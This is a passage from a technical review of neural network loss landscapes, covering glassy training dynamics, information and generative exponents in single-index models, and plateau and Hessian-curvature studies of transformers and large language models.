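3. The loss came close to zero, and aging stopped. The weights then drifted around the bottom of the landscape, driven by the randomness of the training steps.

The spin glass ages too, but its loss settles near that of the threshold minima. The networks reached the lowest possible loss, whereas under the theory of Choromanska and colleagues they would have stopped at the top of the band. Baity-Jesi and colleagues attribute the slowing in training to a growing number of flat directions. Their two-layer network is a good control, because networks of that kind provably have no barriers if they are wide enough, and it slowed down in the same way.

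They then cut the two-layer network to 10 hidden units and trained it on the same kind of images. The loss levelled off well above zero, and the displacement curves developed a plateau like that of a glass. From this they conjectured a phase transition between an easy phase, in which the network has more than enough parameters and bad minima play no role, and a hard phase with a rough landscape. The evidence for the hard phase comes from one very small network, which may be unable to fit the data, so a final loss above zero does not by itself show that it was trapped.

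Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, followed up with Langevin dynamics, in which the experimenter sets the noise strength instead of it changing with the weights as in ordinary training. They found a transition at which the landscape becomes trivial, as well as the known transition between too few and enough parameters. In the rough phases, the dynamics never froze at non-zero temperature and the weights showed no sign of glass-like confinement, though the networks did age at low temperature. Taken together, the two studies show much clearer evidence of glass-like slowness in trained networks than of glass-like trapping.

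### One neuron and the order of the signal

The comparison with tensor PCA is nearly exact for a single neuron trained on a single-index model. In this model, the input x is Gaussian with n independent coordinates, and the label is y = f(⟨x, u⟩), where u is a hidden unit vector and f is a known function. The neuron has activation f and a unit weight vector σ, and training has to recover u. Bonnaire and colleagues note that phase retrieval is the case f(z) = z².

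The calculation uses the Hermite polynomials, which are z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z, z⁴ − 6z² + 3 and so on. Under a Gaussian distribution, polynomials of different order have zero average product. If one of the two inputs is ⟨x, u⟩ and the other ⟨x, σ⟩, two polynomials of the same order j have an average product proportional to m^j, where m is again the correlation between σ and u. Write f as a sum of these polynomials, scaled to have average square one, with coefficients α_j. The squared loss averaged over all inputs is then

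2 Σ_j α_j²(1 − m^j).

For f(z) = z², the average loss is 4(1 − m²), as in phase retrieval. A random start has m of order n^{−1/2}, so the term with the lowest power of m dominates. The loss near the start is therefore a constant minus 2α_p²m^p, where p is the lowest order above zero with a non-zero coefficient. The m^p term has the same form as the signal term for a spiked tensor of order p.

The number p is the information exponent. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) traces it to work by Dudeja and Hsu in 2018 and by Ben Arous and colleagues in 2021. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) gives an exponent of 1 for the ReLU, 2 for |z| and z², and 4 for z²e^{−z²}. Ordinary activation functions therefore tend to give an easy start.

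The exponent determines how much data training needs. Suppose stochastic gradient descent uses every example once, with step size η. For p > 2 and ignoring constants:

1. The average step raises m by ηm^{p−1}.
2. A single example gives a gradient of squared length about n, almost all of it perpendicular to u. Rescaling σ to unit length then reduces m by about η²nm.
3. The correlation grows only if the gain exceeds this loss, so η must be below m^{p−2}/n. At a random start that is n^{−p/2}.
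4. Growing from n^{−1/2} to a constant takes about n^{(p−2)/2}/η steps, which is n^{p−1}.

The loss in the second step has the same origin as the entropic pull on Langevin dynamics. Ben Arous and colleagues proved in 2021 that n^{p−1} examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Because each example is new, the noise doesn't form a fixed rough landscape with spurious minima that could trap the dynamics. The difficulty comes entirely from the flatness of the landscape at the equator. This makes it the clearest case of a slow start in a network, although it involves only one neuron and Gaussian inputs.

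### Lowering the exponent

The labels contain more information about u than training with the squared loss uses. For example, if y = z³ − 3z, where z = ⟨x, u⟩, the information exponent is 3, so the average of yz is zero. But the average of y³z is 324, so cubing the labels before training lowers the exponent to 1 and gives the signal a slope at the equator. The generative exponent, introduced in 2024, is the lowest information exponent achievable by transforming the labels in this way, so it never exceeds the information exponent of the original problem.

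For polynomials it equals 2 if f is even and 1 otherwise. An even f has the same value at z and −z, so no transformation of the labels can produce a linear term. For y = z⁴ − 6z² + 3, squaring the labels is enough to reach 2, because y²(z² − 1) has a nonzero average, 192.

The table gives the approximate number of examples for n = 10,000, without constants. Values for exponent 2 include a factor ln n.

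| Label as a function of z | Information exponent | Examples, each used once | Generative exponent | Examples at that exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 10⁴ | 1 | 10⁴ |
| z² | 2 | 9 × 10⁴ | 2 | 9 × 10⁴ |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 10⁸ | 1 | 10⁴ |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 10¹² | 2 | 9 × 10⁴ |

Changing the labels amounts to changing the loss. Training can also make the change by itself if it uses an example twice, as *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) explains. Let the neuron have activation g and let h = ⟨σ, x⟩. A gradient step that rewards agreement between output and label adds ηy·g′(h)·x to σ. Since x has squared length about n, the neuron's input on the same example is now

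h + ηn·y·g′(h).

The next gradient on this example is y·g′(h + ηn·y·g′(h))·x. Expanding it in powers of y gives terms with y² and y³, so the second visit acts like training on transformed labels. This requires a step size of order 1/n, because much smaller steps leave h almost unchanged and the extra terms vanish. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) describes a phase transition in the learning rate between the two exponents.

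*Repetita Iuvant* (2024) reports that, with data repetition, about n examples suffice to learn z³ − 3z and about n ln n to learn z⁴ − 6z² + 3. With large batches of about n examples, learning the cubic takes a constant number of steps and learning the quartic takes about ln n. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) finds the same division. Functions that are even and have exponent above 1 cannot be learned in any fixed number of large-batch steps, even with reuse. Their signal has curvature but no slope at the equator, so the correlation has to grow exponentially from n^{−1/2}, as in the spiked matrix model.

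*From Information to Generative Exponent* notes that the best proven bounds for gradient flow on a fixed data set, with the squared loss, still depend on the information exponent. This is surprising because the flow reuses every example continuously, which one would expect to help. The bounds may be loose, or the flow may lack the benefit of large steps.

*Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (2024) points out that the generative exponent, like the information exponent, depends only on the lowest-order term. If there are several equally strong hidden directions and this term is quadratic, it identifies only the space they span, as with equal spikes in a matrix. Finding the individual directions then requires higher-order terms.

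The exponents also describe the limits of fast methods, which need more examples than the statistical minimum. According to the survey, very wide two-layer networks trained with noisy gradient descent can learn from the minimum number of examples, but they need exponential memory or running time. The spiked tensor has the same kind of gap between its statistical and algorithmic thresholds.

### Plateaus and curvature in current networks

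Nobody can list the minima of a language model's loss, and the model's inputs are far from Gaussian, so researchers mostly measure the loss curve and the local curvature.

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), Gopalani and Hu trained small transformers on algorithmic tasks. The loss often stayed flat for a long time and then fell abruptly. During the plateau, the models typically solved part of the task and produced repetitive output, while their internal representations of different tokens became nearly parallel. The attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on the others, slowly improved. Changing these weights by hand changed the length of the plateau, so their slow learning is a cause of the delay. The repetition and the parallel representations also appear early in the pretraining of the language models Pythia and OLMo.

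In the spiked models, a flat loss can hide progress in two ways. Descent can start slowly, with m growing from n^{−1/2} long before the loss changes noticeably. In the combined matrix and tensor model, descent can also reach former minima that have become saddles. Distinguishing these explanations in neural networks would require tracking the lowest eigenvalues of the Hessian through the plateau and checking whether one of the corresponding eigenvectors points towards the solution, as researchers did in phase retrieval. Under either explanation, the plateau was not a bad minimum, because the networks left it.

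Curvature measurements on large models are recent. Most earlier studies used networks of about 10 million parameters, according to *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026). The paper proposes "critical sharpness", a quantity that takes less compute to measure and is based on the fact that training becomes unstable when the curvature is too high for the step size. It can be used to track the directions of highest curvature in large language models. However, sharpness gives no information about the lowest eigenvalues, and whether a point is a minimum or a saddle depends on those.

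*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimates the full Hessian spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. The estimated spectrum has very large negative eigenvalues, so the released weights are not at a minimum of the measured loss, which still curves steeply downward in some directions. The paper measures this loss on a small public collection of Wikipedia text cut into 64-token pieces, not on the training data, which OpenAI has not published. The estimate also uses ten iterations of the numerical method, and the paper describes the plot as "only indicative". If the result also holds for the training loss, training at this scale ends well before descent reaches any minimum, good or bad.

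In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens, stopped at intermediate points and replaced the loss there with a quadratic approximation. Training on the approximation predicted the real dynamics for up to 10% of the run. A quadratic function has no spurious minima, and descent on it moves separately along each eigenvector, as it does for the spiked matrix, so over such stretches training behaves as if the landscape were simple. They also found that the Hessian's spectrum depends on the batch size, the optimiser's rescaling of the gradient and the stage of training, so no single random matrix describes it.

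These measurements are consistent with training that slows down on flat stretches and seldom gets trapped. They cannot show whether bad minima are absent or merely avoided, because they cover only the neighbourhood of the paths that training took. The planar ReLU networks show that such minima can exist at any width.
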